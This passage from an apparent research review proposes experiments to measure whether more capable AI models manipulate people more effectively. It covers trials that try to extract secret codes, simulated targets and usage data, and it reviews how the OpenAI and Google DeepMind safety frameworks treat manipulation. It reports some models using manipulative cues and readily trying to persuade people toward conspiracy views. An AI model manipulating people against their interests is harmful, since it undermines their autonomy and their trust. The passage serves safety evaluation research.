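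### Varying the target

The gap-dependent curve makes predictions about targets as well as persuaders, and existing data slightly support it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But people who know more about an issue may also hold firmer views on it, which could make them harder to persuade. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of firmer views, researchers could teach a random half of the participants about the issue before the conversation.

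Researchers could also warn some participants that the other side has a hidden goal. Warnings hardly helped the shoppers in the hidden advertising experiment, and people seem to be poor at noticing falsehoods even after a long conversation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A warning might therefore make people doubt true and false claims alike.

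A more useful experiment would give some participants an independent AI adviser that checks claims during the conversation. Researchers could pair weak and strong persuaders with weak and strong advisers. Under the gap-dependent curve, upgrading both together should leave the persuasive effect unchanged. If the effect rises, better defensive AI won't be enough to protect people.

### Repeated contact and higher stakes

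The threat model often involves months of contact, but most experiments measure one conversation. In a follow-up to the first *Levers* experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated change lasted until the next one, the total just after each conversation would be 10, then 14, then 15.6. It would never exceed 16.7 (10 / (1 − 0.4)).

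Five monthly conversations should therefore produce a change of about 16.5 points if each works independently of the others. A much larger change would suggest that the model was building trust, as the politician's AI adviser did, and a smaller one would suggest that people became more vigilant, as quiz takers did with Claude. Researchers could repeat the trial with weaker and stronger models to see whether capability helps more over several conversations than in one.

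To test higher stakes, researchers could give each participant a secret code and £1, £10 or £100, which they keep only if they don't reveal the code within two weeks. AI models and trained humans would try to get the code using any tactic an ethics committee permitted. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts that AI will do no better than the trained humans, particularly when people have £100 to lose. If stronger models keep succeeding at stakes where weaker models and humans fail, that would be some of the best evidence for the claim.

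### Ethical limits

Even £100 supplied by the researchers is a much smaller stake than a career or a life. No ethics committee would let researchers test whether a model can persuade a laboratory assistant to release a pathogen. Participants also have to consent, and people who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than usual, or less careful because they trust the researchers to keep them safe. The covert study on Reddit avoided this problem only by deceiving people who had not consented to take part. Linch reports that, for practical and ethical reasons, practitioners find it hard to bring out a model's full persuasive ability in the laboratory.

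Some of the limits are less severe than they look. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. With the staff's general consent, a company could let an AI agent try to get a password from them at some point during the year. The employees would believe the stakes were real, but the password would not give access to anything.

Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because they contain personal information and partly because conversations labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive model. Other researchers can check the published measurements but can't study exactly what the persuaders wrote in most of the conversations.

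### Simulated targets

Researchers could use language models as simulated targets to test dangerous tactics without exposing anyone to them. The results would be useful only if the simulated targets responded as people would.

Simulations do surprisingly well on ordinary survey experiments. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, and its predicted effects correlated .85 with the real ones. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted the people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced those answers two weeks later.

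Neither study tested a long conversation with a persuader that adapts to the target. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. A persuader that practises on a simulation may learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes, so a message that works on simulated guards may fail on real ones.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that automated tests and human studies can give different results. In automated tests that included conversations with simulated users, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not the researchers had told it to manipulate. In a study with real people, the two models' effects did not differ significantly. Because the automated tests counted only attempts, their results alone could have given the impression that Gemini had become better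 at manipulation.

Researchers could check simulated targets by testing the same 20 or so models and tactics on both simulations and people, keeping some of the human results hidden until the simulations are complete. If the simulations rank the hidden cases correctly, they would be a cheap way to choose which conditions to test on people. They still couldn't replace people in studies of how someone behaves under serious pressure.

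### Usage data

Developers hold records of far more conversations than any experiment could collect, including long relationships and high-stakes decisions. They can study these without reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, remove private details and group similar ones, so analysts see only patterns shared by many users.

Such patterns still lack a control group, but developers often have one when they give a new model to a random share of users first. They could compare how often the two groups later report having quit a job, stopped a medicine or cut off a relative, and publish only the totals. If these outcomes changed with each more capable model even when the company kept post-training the same, that would be evidence about real influence that laboratory studies can't provide. The records would miss anything users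 don't mention, and companies may be reluctant to publish results that make their products look harmful.

### What developers measure now

OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangerous abilities the company tests for. The highest threshold for persuasion, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is very close to the ability in the threat model.

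The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops persuasion and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Manipulation probably fits the last criterion worst, because its effects often build up slowly and people can reverse their opinions. OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

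Harmful manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law. It defines three levels of risk for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch a propaganda campaign, but it doesn't measure whether each new model is more persuasive than the last.

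Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and it remains in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The definition doesn't specify how much beliefs or behavior must change, or in how many people, and the company describes the threshold as exploratory. Version 3.1 introduced lower warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation.

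Other organisations test models' willingness to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to persuade when the topic was a conspiracy theory or merely controversial, and tried less often when it was a plainly harmful act.

The study of Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor comes closer to testing whether more capable models are better at manipulation. It had 610 participants and, like the later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, compared written cards with models instructed to manipulate. Both models had more effect than the cards on most measures, but Google DeepMind found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that neither came near the level that would trigger a warning. In the company's cybersecurity tests, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro solved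 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

This is some evidence that manipulation improves more slowly than other skills. But the study would usually have missed a difference between models smaller than about 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on how many participants were assigned to each model. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 1,600 people per model.
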